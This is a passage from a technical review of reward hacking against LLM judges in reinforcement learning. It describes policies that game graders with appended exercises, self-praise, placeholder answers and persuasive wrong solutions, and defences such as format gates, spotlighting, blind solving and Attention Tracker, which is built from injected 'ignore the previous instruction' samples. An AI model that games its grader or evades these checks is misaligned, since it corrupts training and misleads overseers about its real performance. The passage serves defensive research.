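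Lyu and colleagues reached nearly the same condition using a different approach. Their false-positive rate is the share of problems on which the judge accepts a fixed string, and their corrected score compares that rate with the judge's general acceptance rate. Both results imply that a trick has to work on a larger share of problems than honest attempts do, which is easiest when the policy still fails most of its prompts.

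Patches therefore differ in value even if they remove equally many errors. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a checker that had both kinds of weakness. Removing the wrong answer that worked everywhere left the policy with 98.7% accuracy, while removing the same number of scattered errors left it with 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The checker's rewards stayed above 97% in every case, so it was impossible to tell from them which repair was better.

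In this experiment, a shared mistake was always the same two digits. A policy can also reuse a method while changing the exact text, for example by appending different exercises or by refusing every request with a rule adapted to it. Larger models probably generalize such methods across prompts, but the experiment doesn't test this. Until someone tests it, it makes sense to patch the grader against text that works after any question before patching it against errors that depend on a particular question.

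### Text that travels with good answers

Self-praise and similar additions can also appear in correct responses, which the judge rightly accepts. GRPO reinforces the whole response, so rewarding a correct solution that ends in self-praise also makes self-praise more likely. Exposure omits these rewards because it counts only wrong responses.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also rewarded any response containing a chosen word. The effect on accuracy depended heavily on the word. When it was "Certainly", the models put it in front of mostly sound working, and their accuracy improved before leveling off too low. When it was "python", the models wrote code and invented its output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

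The researchers then tried many three-token phrases as the trigger. They measured how often the model used each phrase before training and whether responses containing it were better than average. Phrases that went with bad responses caused collapse if they were common and tended to disappear if they were rare. Rare phrases that went with good responses often spread, because honest successes made them more common until the model could rely on them alone.

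Wang and colleagues, who built biases such as a preference for self-praise into a reward, saw a similar relationship. The policy exploited the bias in six runs, at steps ranging from 68 to 478. It never did so in two other runs, where the researchers think the rewarded feature was too rare. The policy generally exploited the biased feature sooner if that feature had tended to appear in successful responses during the first 60 steps. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) models this effect with mathematics from evolutionary biology, where a trait can spread because it occurs alongside something that selection favors.

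A developer should therefore count a pattern's appearances in all rewarded responses, right or wrong. An appended exercise that mostly follows correct solutions has few false positives at first, so exposure alone would rank it low. Training could still make it common, and the policy could then use it on problems it can't solve.

### How strong the judge needs to be

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared two views of what determines how quickly judge hacking happens. The first is that the gap in ability between policy and judge determines the speed, so a much stronger judge should be safe even if it makes some mistakes. The second is that the judge's own quality matters most, whatever it is grading. The study used 12 pairings of a policy and a judge on grade-school mathematics. The policies had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had no reference answer.

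The table shows the results for the smaller policy. The judge's ability is the chance that it scored a correct solution above a wrong one before training.

| Judge | Ability | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% |
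| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% |

Better judges ended up accepting fewer wrong answers, and the larger judge in each family did better. Size was less informative across families, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters show. Even the best of them accepted almost half of the policy's wrong answers by the end.

The evidence on speed is less clear. The smaller policy fooled the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge about 3.5 times sooner than the larger policy fooled the 7-billion-parameter one, even though the gap in ability was wider in the first pairing. This contradicts the gap theory, but 12 pairings were too few to distinguish between the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the study doesn't show what happens when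 a policy is clearly more capable than its judge.

The policies fooled these judges with fluent wrong solutions instead of odd strings. In one example, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge accepted this solution, and a list of suspicious phrases would not catch a response like it.

A rough calculation shows how often a judge without a reference answer can reward ordinary wrong solutions. The smaller policy wrote 64 responses per step, and about 78% of them were wrong at the start. The Qwen 7B judge accepted 16% of wrong answers, so about eight wrong solutions passed at each step, or one in every eight responses. (This treats the reward as pass or fail, though it was actually a graded score.) Training discourages the typical wrong solution, which the judge rejects, but it can reinforce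 the more persuasive kinds. With so many wrong solutions already passing, a policy may never need to append an exercise.

### An audit before training

A developer can turn these findings into a test that takes a small fraction of the training time:

1. Collect candidate patterns. Start with the ones that other groups have reported, including appended exercises, invented rules, false endings and self-praise. Then read the starting policy's wrong responses that the judge accepts. Include ordinary wrong solutions as a pattern of their own.
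2. Measure how often the judge accepts each pattern, using the template and settings planned for training. Lyu and colleagues tested exact strings because acceptance of one string could differ from its family's average by up to 67 percentage points. For appended content, add the text to several hundred failed attempts, and record how often the judge accepts the same attempts without it.
3. Sample the starting policy on the prompts it will train on, and count how often it writes each pattern. Use the exact checkpoint that will enter reinforcement learning, since fine-tuning can change these rates.
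4. Multiply the two rates by the number of responses per step. Calculate the corrected score as well, and note how often the pattern appears in correct responses.
5. Rank the patterns, separately for hard and easy prompts, and patch those at the top. Give priority to text that works after any question.
6. Repeat the audit after each patch, because the next pattern on the list may need only a few more steps.

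Longer runs require larger samples. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 responses per policy and difficulty level, about 5% of a run. A pattern that doesn't appear in 4,000 responses probably has a true rate below 0.075%, or about one in 1,300. That sample was large enough for 300 steps, where every winning pattern in the main runs needed about 30 accepted instances in a sample of that size. A run of five million responses could contain 300 instances of a pattern that appears once in 18,000, and ruling out that rate would take about 53,000 responses with no instances.

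Direct sampling takes too much compute for still rarer patterns. The research group EleutherAI has studied importance sampling, which deliberately makes the rare behavior more frequent and then corrects the estimate to account for this. It warns that the estimate is difficult because so many different texts can exploit the same weakness. A developer who searches for one wording of an invented rule will underestimate how often the policy writes such rules.

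The audit can also miss a pattern that nobody thought to include. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by testing which way a verifier errs. The researchers wrote explanations that ranged from precise to heavily padded, and measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two. A verifier that couldn't detect padding chose the worse explanation 21% of the time. The policy trained on it learned to cite about eight factors where three were enough, and its score reached 0.94 while the true quality of its explanations fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The test predicted the kind of failure well, but the amount of damage varied between replications. A developer could test a judge the same way, by comparing clean responses with versions that have an extra exercise, rule or compliment.

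Exposure is better for ranking patterns within a run than for comparing runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained coding models in 325 runs where a response could pass by exploiting a weakness in the tests. Models that cheated more often before training did not always start cheating on a large scale sooner. Writing more responses per prompt could make large-scale cheating start earlier, as exposure would predict. Putting easy prompts first also made it start earlier than many other orders did, possibly because this grouped the hard prompts together later in training, when few correct solutions competed with the cheating.

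Deng and colleagues instead fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict when a larger one would begin to cheat. Its estimate of the typical onset was off by 11% on average. Using the simulator to choose the order of prompts delayed the onset by an average of 97% compared with four standard orders. The simulator is useful if a developer plans many similar runs and can detect the cheating reliably. For a single run against a judge with unknown weaknesses, the audit takes fewer resources and is more helpful for deciding what to patch.

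A judge's false-positive rate can also change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A policy that improves during training may therefore write more convincing mistakes than the ones in the audit. In a long run, the measurements are worth repeating on intermediate checkpoints, even if the judge and its prompt haven't changed.

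## Restricting what reaches the judge

Patching one pattern at a time is slow because, as Lyu and colleagues found, a policy that loses one trick may turn to another within 20 steps. A developer can instead limit what the policy can show the judge. A format constraint is a fixed rule on the shape of a response, which a program checks before it gives any reward. Context isolation controls which parts of a response the judge reads, and labels those parts as material to grade.

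### A format rule as a gate

Rahman and colleagues stopped solution appending with a rule that has three conditions. A response had to contain exactly one answer tag and exactly one boxed expression, and nothing could follow the answer. A program checked this and multiplied the result by the judge's verdict:

$$r(s) = \mathbb{1}[\text{valid format}] \cdot y$$

Here *s* is the response and *y* is 1 if the judge answers Yes and 0 if it answers No. The first factor is 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise, so a response in the wrong format scores 0 whatever the judge answers.

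The response to the walking problem gave 2.5 inside an answer tag and then worked through a matrix exercise twice. It meets the first condition because the exercise has no answer tag. It fails the second because the exercise has its own boxed result, and the third because the exercise comes after the answer. The rule reduces the reward for the judge's Yes from 1.0 to 0 × 1 = 0.

Under this rule, a response with appended text scores 0, the same as an honest failure, so appending no longer raises the reward. But if all 16 responses to a problem score 0, GRPO makes no update, so the habit fades only in groups where a well-formed response succeeds.

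The run that used this rule and a judge that explained its marks averaged 47.4% across six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on ground-truth answers and 34.5% for the policy before reinforcement learning. On each year's AIME, the lead over ground truth is only one problem out of 30, but it remains when scores are averaged over 16 sampled answers per problem, at about 45.2% against 41.4%.

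The ground-truth reward had no format factor, so this comparison doesn't isolate what the judge contributed. The comparison with the unrestricted runs, where accuracy fell to near zero, is better evidence of the rule's effect. Even there, the rule may have helped in two ways, because allowing only one box also prevents extra boxes from causing errors when a program scores the benchmark.

Even with the rule, training with two of the judges worked less well than training with an answer key. On MATH-500 and the two AIME sets, the ground-truth policy averaged about 38%, against 34.0% with the judge that only marked steps and 33.5% with the outcome judge.

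### What the rule can't see

The program checks only the format of a response, so a model can still put unwanted text in the permitted part. For example, the *ScalePRM* policy learned to split its solutions into ever smaller steps while the format rule was in force. One problem printed in the paper asks for the sum of the number bases in which 17 divides 97. An early and a later solution both give the correct answer, 70, but the later one uses whole steps for remarks such as that 97 is written in base *b*.

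Rahman and colleagues also tried dividing each step's reward by the number of steps. The policy responded by putting its entire solution into a single step, which the judge usually marked correct. No condition about answers and boxes would prevent either trick.

The rule would also pass the kind of response described in *PAPO*, where a policy gave up on a hard problem, solved an easier one and presented the result as the answer to the hard one, because such a response has one answer, one box and nothing afterwards. A reference answer would expose the switch, but the *ScalePRM* judges had no reference answers.

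Finally, the rule works only if the answer has a recognisable slot. In an essay, the whole response is the answer, so "nothing after the answer" has no clear meaning. A developer could require the policy to put the essay between two tags, and discard everything outside them. That would have removed the invented "context" below the refused essay, but only until the policy learned to write it inside the tags.

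### What strict formats cost

A strict rule denies rewards to some good responses. The number depends on how well the policy already follows the format. Lyu and colleagues checked 200 responses from an instruction-tuned model by hand and found that their answer-checking program was wrong about only five, all of them correct answers that the model had left unboxed.

Base models can fare much worse. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) compared training with and without a penalty of −1 for responses that broke the required format. With the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly became longer without becoming more accurate. The paper attributes this to the penalty punishing many correct attempts early on, when the models couldn't yet follow the format.

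*PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a rule close to the one in *ScalePRM* could cause early collapse and substantially worse results. The rule allowed fewer than 70 characters after the final boxed answer, to stop the policy from adding gibberish. It would also be a poor defence against appended exercises, because its code looks for the last box in the response. An exercise that ends with its own box would pass, so a rule meant to stop appending has to count the boxes.

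The *ScalePRM* rule was even stricter but did no such damage, most likely because Rahman and colleagues had already fine-tuned their policy on the required format. A developer can estimate the damage in advance by sampling the starting policy and counting how many correct responses the rule would reject. If there are many, it makes sense to teach the format before enforcing it.

Where a program already checks the answer, a format reward may not be worth adding. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) found no significant difference in performance with or without one. But when a judge grades the answer, a format requirement may be the only thing that stops an appended second problem from earning the reward.

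### Why deductions are weaker than a gate

Many developers add or subtract points for format instead of using a gate. This can teach the policy to collect the format points and neglect the task. *FrameThinker* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about long videos by choosing which frames to look at. When its format reward was about as large as its accuracy reward, the model learned to guess immediately, because every attempt to look at more frames risked a format error. The developers dropped the format reward.

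*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how easily format can outweigh correctness in a reward. Among its base rewards, a response gains 0.5 for each of four tags that appears exactly once and loses 1.0 for each that is missing or duplicated. It gains 3.0 for an exactly correct number and loses 1.5 for a wrong one. The tags can therefore change the reward by 6 points, while correctness can change it by only 4.5. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, recommends multiplying the correctness reward by the format score, so that a wrong answer scores equally badly however well it is formatted.

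The most detailed test of deductions comes from Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The models had to reason inside one pair of tags and answer inside another, but sometimes they stated the answer without reasoning or put the reasoning outside the tags. The reward subtracted a penalty for each fault:

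$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

*R*<sub>binary</sub> is 1 for a correct answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. *P*<sub>answer</sub> measures how closely the reasoning resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and applies only above a threshold. *P*<sub>structural</sub> is a fixed penalty for writing too much before the reasoning begins.

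| Model and test questions | Format violations, without and with penalties | Accuracy, without and with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, same exam | 23%, 5% | 34%, 40% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, same exam | 11%, 6% | 41%, 42% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, other health questions | 45%, 20% | 19%, 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, other health questions | 32%, 36% | 20%, 15% |

The penalties helped Qwen on both sets of questions, but Llama got worse on unfamiliar ones. Each set had only 200 questions, and the reported spreads are wide. The violation rate came from the same kind of check as the penalties, so a lower rate mainly shows that the policy learned to satisfy that check. Neither penalty applies to text after the answer, so neither would have reduced the reward for the matrix exercise.

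A deduction has a further weakness when a judge supplies the main reward and the model is trained with GRPO. Suppose that 15 honest attempts at a hard problem score 0. The sixteenth response appends an exercise, the judge accepts it for a reward of 1, and a program deducts 0.8 for bad format. The response still scores 0.2, the highest in its group. GRPO divides each response's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. The deduction shrinks both by the same factor, so the response's advantage is +3.9, the same as without the deduction. A smaller reward therefore discourages the trick only in groups where honest attempts also succeed. Such groups are rare on hard problems, where Lyu and colleagues saw all the exploitation they found.

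The same objection applies to the milder scheme in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), which subtracts less than 1 for a format error so that correct answers in the wrong format keep a small positive reward. This is fair when the verdict on the answer is reliable, but if the format rule exists because the verdict might be wrong, only a gate or a deduction at least as large as the possible gain removes the incentive to break the rule.

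### Marking where the response begins and ends

The mildest form of context isolation puts delimiters, such as quotation marks or a line of dashes, around the response in the judge's prompt and tells the judge to treat everything between them as material for grading. Agent developers use the same method against prompt injection. *RAISED* (2026) describes a version in which the program encloses every tool's output in double angle brackets and tells the model not to follow any instructions found there. Marking untrusted text is called spotlighting.

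A policy can learn to imitate ordinary delimiters, so a developer could choose a new random marker for every prompt, leaving no fixed string to learn. Alternatively, a program could delete anything resembling a marker from the response before the judge reads it.

*Robustness via Referencing* (2025) describes a stronger form of spotlighting, which joins the words of the untrusted text with a special character such as "^". Because the character runs through the whole text, anything after a false ending is still marked. Mathematical text would need a different character, because "^" also indicates powers. Marking the text does little about an appended exercise, which is part of the response and belongs inside the markers.

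A model can also learn to separate instructions from data. StruQ teaches this by fine-tuning a model on examples that contain injected commands, so that it follows its original instruction instead. As the comparison with prompt injection showed, this kind of training protects much better against commands than against misleading content.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested several of these defences on judges. They took deliberately poor translations, added text intended to raise the score, and measured how often it worked. The table shows averages over six translation directions.

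| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Change from no defence | Normal grading preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters around the response | 61% | 1 point worse | 93% |
| Instructions repeated after the response | 64% | 4 points worse | 92% |
| Warning about manipulation | 62% | 2 points worse | 93% |
| Structured prompt with reserved markers, adapted from StruQ | 60% | 6 points better | 84% |
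| Second model that screens each response | 27% | 32 points better | 67% |
| Splitting words into unusual fragments | 17% | 43 points better | 30% |

Results varied by more than ten points between translation directions, so any effect of the simple defences was too small to measure. The two defences that worked also disrupted ordinary grading. The screening model let through only two thirds of the clean responses (last column), so using a filter like it in training would deny a reward to one good response in three.

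An attack counted as successful if it raised the score even slightly more than any change in quality justified, so these rates don't show how often a judge would pass a failed solution. Li and colleagues also applied StruQ only through the prompt, without the fine-tuning that provides most of the method's protection. Their results are discouraging for delimiters but leave open how well a judge fine-tuned with StruQ would do.

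These tests used prepared responses and no policy in training. Liu and colleagues came closest to a test inside a training loop, with a policy that learned to get past marker lines and explicit warnings. No published experiment appears to compare training runs with and without spotlighting, or to train a policy against a judge with StruQ-style fine-tuning. There is reason to expect both defenses to work less well in training than in a fixed test. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), prepared attacks on agents succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and against repeated instructions, but people who could adapt their attempts produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on repeated instructions.

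### Repeating the question after the response

Repeating the task after the untrusted text, known as sandwiching, adds only a few tokens to a judge's prompt, because the task has to be repeated after only one response. *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) gives a sample prompt for spam detection that places an email between dashes, then repeats that the task is to identify spam and that the email is the text between the dashes. For the train question used earlier, the prompt could end by asking whether the response correctly gives the number of minutes from 14:10 to 16:45.

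Repetition might help more against appended problems than the table suggests. The outcome judge's prompt in *ScalePRM* ended by asking only whether "the answer" was correct, and after an appended matrix exercise, the nearest answer was the one to the exercise. Restating the original problem there removes the ambiguity, and it would also help if the judges had learned to rely on whatever came last. Li and colleagues tested repetition against text designed to manipulate the judge, which is a different problem. A developer with saved examples of appended exercises could test this in an afternoon.

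Neither delimiters nor repetition removes anything from the judge's view, so they lose no information. That is also their limit.

### Passing only the answer

A program can extract the final answer and send the judge nothing else from the response. The judge then compares that answer with a reference and never reads the exercise, the self-praise or the invented rule.

The program has to decide which answer to extract. In the walking example, the answer tag contains 2.5, which a judge can compare with the reference, 204, and reject. The last boxed expression is the matrix result, which the judge should also reject. But if the policy had solved the walking problem and then appended the exercise, a program that extracts the last box would have discarded a correct answer. Extraction therefore works best with a rule that allows only one answer per response.

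Even a few characters can mislead a judge, as the lone "{" did. A program can block much of this by checking that the extracted text has the expected type, such as a number. If the answer and the reference are both numbers, a program can usually compare them too, so the judge is needed only for answers that can be phrased in different ways.

For code, the equivalent is to extract the program and remove its comments, since false claims in comments have misled some code reviewers. Doing this also removes any explanation a reader might need.

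The main drawback of showing the judge only the final answer is that it loses the reasoning. A judge that sees only "204" can't tell a sound derivation from a lucky guess. Without a reference answer, it would have to solve the problem itself to know whether 204 is right.

### Having the judge solve the problem first

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, experimented with Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics. The same model wrote answers and judged them without a reference answer, then trained on pairs in which it had accepted one answer and rejected another. Zhou suppressed the model's usual reasoning to keep its accuracy low. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

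Even with an added instruction to recompute the answer and reject it if unsure, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When Zhou instead required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, the rate fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the model's answer both times. The test covered 128 problems, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer. A Llama judge's rate also fell, to 3.5%.

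In the strictest version, blind solving, the judge never sees the response. The judge solves the problem itself, and a program accepts the response only if its final answer matches the judge's. On the full test set of 1,319 problems, this method accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

Zhou also derives a limit on the errors. If the judge reaches its answer independently, it can accept a wrong response only by making the same mistake, so

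$$\text{false-positive rate} \le 1 - \text{solve accuracy}$$

where solve accuracy is the judge's own success rate on the problems that the policy got wrong. Zhou's judge solved about 93% of problems, which puts the limit near 7%. The recompute prompt's 71.9% is ten times higher, so that judge can't have been solving the problems independently, whatever its instructions. A developer can run the same check on any judge that is supposed to work out the answer for itself.

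Blind solving is one of the few isolation methods tested as a training reward. Over three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the reward prevented the exploit without teaching the policy much, at least in two short rounds. Zhou repeated the test with a Gemma policy and a Qwen judge and again saw no inflation. Committing to an answer with the response in view worked on answers that a policy had optimised against a different kind of judge, but it has not been tested as a training reward.

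Requiring a judge to write its own answer before grading can fail if the judge can already see the policy's response. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 had to write its own answer first, but it copied the policy's. Using two separate calls is safer, because the judge writes its answer before any text from the policy enters the prompt.

A blind judge's answer doesn't depend on the response, so the judge only has to solve each problem once. For 32 questions with 16 responses each, it in effect writes an answer key of 32 solutions instead of giving 512 verdicts. Rahman and colleagues found that the key has to come from a model other than the policy. When they used the majority answer among the policy's own 16 solutions, training went well at first but collapsed after 150 steps, when the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

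When the judge must commit to its own answer first, the policy can earn rewards only on problems the judge can solve. Zhou tested this on programming problems by picking the response the judge rated highest out of 16. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first reduced the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true one from 38 points to 23. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 points to 64. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out essays and most advice.

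### When the reasoning itself counts

Extraction and blind solving work only for grading final answers. To grade a proof, an explanation for a student or the individual steps of a solution, the judge has to see most of what the policy wrote. The best result in *ScalePRM* came from a judge that read every step.

A developer can still cut the response at the end of its first complete answer and give the judge only the text before the cut. In the walking example, the judge would read the failed attempt and nothing about matrices. Cutting is gentler than the gate because a correct solution keeps its reward even if the policy rambles afterwards. But GRPO would reinforce the rambling along with the solution, so responses may grow longer. The policy could also put an exercise before the real attempt, and the cut wouldn't remove it. It therefore makes sense to limit the response's length as well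 and to check what the policy writes within that limit.

Giving a step-grading judge the correct answer can distort its marks. When Rahman and colleagues supplied the reference answer to the model that labelled their training data, it tended to mark flawed steps correct if the final answer was right, and sound steps incorrect if it was wrong. The judge trained on those labels still scored 66.4 on ProcessBench, better than the 63.9 reached with a single check and no reference, but slightly worse than the 67.5 reached with majority-voted checks and no reference.

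### A judge that filled in the blanks

Restricting the response is not enough if something else in the prompt can supply the answer. Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose research ideas. The model received a research question from a published paper. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, received the question, the model's idea and the paper's abstract, and gave a reward of 1 if the idea matched the paper's method.

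The policy learned to submit placeholders, writing "... your detailed explanation here ..." inside its reasoning tags and "... your answer here ..." inside its answer tags. The judge, which could see the abstract, worked out the missing idea in its own reasoning, compared that idea with the abstract, found a close match and gave the policy full marks.

The average reward stayed near zero for about six epochs (passes through the training questions), then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by the eleventh. Salimi and colleagues found the cause by reading responses that had earned a 1. The wording looks like filler from a format example, so the policy may have picked it up from its own instructions.

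The placeholder would pass the restrictions described so far because it has one answer, in the right place, with nothing after it. Extraction would deliver "... your answer here ..." to the judge intact, and delimiters would correctly mark it as the response. The trick worked because of the reference, which normally protects a judge.

Salimi and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the judge, but they don't describe the change. A program that rejects very short answers and known filler would catch this text. A more general remedy would be to split the judge's work into two calls, as in blind solving but in reverse. The first call would receive only the response and list the methods it proposes, and the second would compare that list with the abstract. An empty response would produce an empty list. Nobody seems to have tested this.

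Salimi and colleagues' final judge uses two models to analyse and debate each idea and a third to decide. On 177 examples labelled by experts, every idea it accepted was a real match, compared with 85% for a single call. But it accepted only 30% of the real matches. The published figures imply that this was about 17 of 55, and with so few acceptances, the true error rate among accepted ideas could still be as high as one in six. They also used these examples to choose between more than 50 prompts, which tends to inflate the chosen prompt's score.

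Rejecting many good ideas is acceptable in this setting because a false acceptance can spread through training, while a false rejection mostly slows training down. Rejections become a problem if so few responses earn a reward that most groups contain no rewarded responses.

### What each kind of task allows

The strictest restriction a developer can use depends on whether the task has a checkable answer and whether the judge can find that answer on its own. Most of the combinations below are inferences from the experiments above, and few have been tested in training.

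| Task | Strictest restriction that fits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with an answer key | One answer slot, compared with the key by a program | Lucky guesses, and correct answers in the wrong format |
| Mathematics without a key, where the judge can solve most problems | Blind solving, with a program comparing the answers | No reward on problems the judge gets wrong |
| Mathematics without a key, where the judge often fails | Format gate, with the solution cut at its first answer | Persuasive errors, padded steps, or a switch to an easier problem |
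| Proofs and graded steps | Format gate, with the problem repeated after the solution | The same, and no final answer to check |
| Short factual answers in free wording | Extracted answer and reference only, with a length limit | Placeholders and strings such as "{" |
| Programming | Tests run by a program; without tests, code with its comments removed | Gaps in the tests, or code that only looks right |
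| Ideas or summaries compared with a target text | Extracted text, described by one call before another sees the target | Vague text that matches almost anything |
| Actions by an agent | Exact checks on the actions, with only free-text fields sent to the judge | Misleading text inside those fields |
| Essays, advice and fiction | Whole response between random markers, with the request repeated | Invented rules, self-praise and false claims of compliance |

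## Testing what a verdict depends on

A judge of essays, proofs or advice has to read most of what the policy writes. If its verdicts look wrong, the developer needs to find out which part of the response they depend on. Asking the judge isn't reliable. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026), researchers deleted words one at a time, checked whether the output changed, and asked the same model to predict the change. The model did not recognise the influence of some words whose deletion had changed the output.

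A developer can instead measure the judge's attention weights as it grades, or change the response and have the judge grade it again.

### Attention Tracker

The attention approach comes from work on prompt injection. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) examined the attention weights at the last token of a prompt, which most directly affects the first word of the output. Certain attention heads put much of their weight on the developer's instruction when the input was ordinary, but that weight shifted to the injected command when the data contained one. This distraction effect, as they called it, was stronger for the kinds of attack that succeeded more often.

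Few heads behave this way, so the method first has to find them. Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, then made a second version of each by adding a command to ignore the previous instruction. They selected a head if its attention to the instruction clearly differed between the two sets:

$$(\mu_{\text{normal}} - k\,\sigma_{\text{normal}}) - (\mu_{\text{attack}} + k\,\sigma_{\text{attack}}) > 0$$

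Here *μ* is the average attention to the instruction, *σ* is its standard deviation and *k* is 4. Suppose a head's attention to the instruction averages 0.60 on normal text, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and 0.25 on attacks, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The result is 0.48 − 0.41 = 0.07, so the head qualifies. In Llama-3-8B, about three of the 1,024 heads qualified.

The focus score averages the selected heads' attention to the instruction:

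$$FS = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{(l,h) \in H} \; \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i^{l,h}$$

*H* is the set of selected heads, *I* is the set of instruction tokens, and *α* is the weight that head *h* in layer *l* gives to token *i*. A score below a chosen threshold signals an injection. The model computes these weights anyway, so the check needs no second run.

Hung and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random clean input. Guessing scores 0.5. On five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, Attention Tracker scored 0.99 to 1.00 on one benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on another. Asking the models whether the text was safe gave scores between 0.49 and 0.92.

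### Successors, and the gap for judges

The method did worse in later tests. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tried it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides commands in the material an agent retrieves, such as bank records. Its average AUROC was 0.57, barely better than guessing. Their own version, AttnDA, learns a weight for every head instead of averaging a few. It reached 0.94 when they trained it on AgentDojo examples, but only 0.62 to 0.65 when trained on other data. These figures are rough because they had only 51 AgentDojo examples.

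Other successors use more of the attention data. *AlignSentinel* (2026) trains a classifier on the attention between every input token and every instruction token. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) uses the attention of the first few tokens of the model's reply. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention to identify which passages led to a given output, which comes closest to what a developer needs for a judge.

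Most detectors tested on judges don't use attention. Li and colleagues tried filters for improbable wording as well as their screening model. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which three detectors, two of which looked for improbable wording, missed 40% to 100% of injections optimised against judges.

In *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, Zang (2025) examined attention in a reward model, a grader used for training that returns a number instead of a written verdict. The model spread its attention fairly evenly when it ranked responses correctly, but its attention rose sharply near the end when it ranked them wrongly. Zang then trained a reward model to distribute its attention differently and used it to reward a policy, but did not check the grader's verdicts during the run. No published study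 appears to have tested an attention-based check on a judge during reinforcement learning.

### Whether attention shows the cause

A high attention weight doesn't prove that a word influenced the output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that very different attention weights can lead to equivalent predictions. Serrano and Smith changed the weights in trained text classifiers in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) and concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance.

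Others have disputed this. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) summarises a rebuttal, "Attention is not not Explanation", which found that the substituted weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal case against attention is mistaken. They isolate what they call the effective part of the weights and report that it has a causal role in the output.

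A detector can be useful without settling this debate, because it only has to score diverted verdicts differently from sound ones. The best evidence that attention can do this comes from *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), which separated injections that changed a model's behaviour from those that failed. Attention Tracker scored 0.949 and 0.887 on successful injections in two models, but 0.691 and 0.636 on failed ones. PIShield, a detector trained to detect whether an injection is present, did better on the failed ones. A developer checking a judge cares more about whether an injection influenced the verdict than whether one is present, which favours attention. But the successful and failed injections also differed in wording and length, and the paper left causal tests to later work.

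A judge's verdict also depends on more than attention. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for components that a model uses both for ratings and for yes-or-no judgments. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found eight shared components, all of them blocks that process each position separately and none of them attention heads. Attention weights would not show what these blocks compute.

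Researchers who want causal evidence from inside a model therefore intervene on it, a shift that *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) studied two models that judge summaries, switching off each of the 1,024 attention heads in turn and measuring how the rating changed. In one judge, Themis, a narrow band of heads in layers 10 and 11 had nearly all the effect. Switching off heads gives much stronger evidence than reading the weights, but testing every head on one response takes more than a thousand runs.

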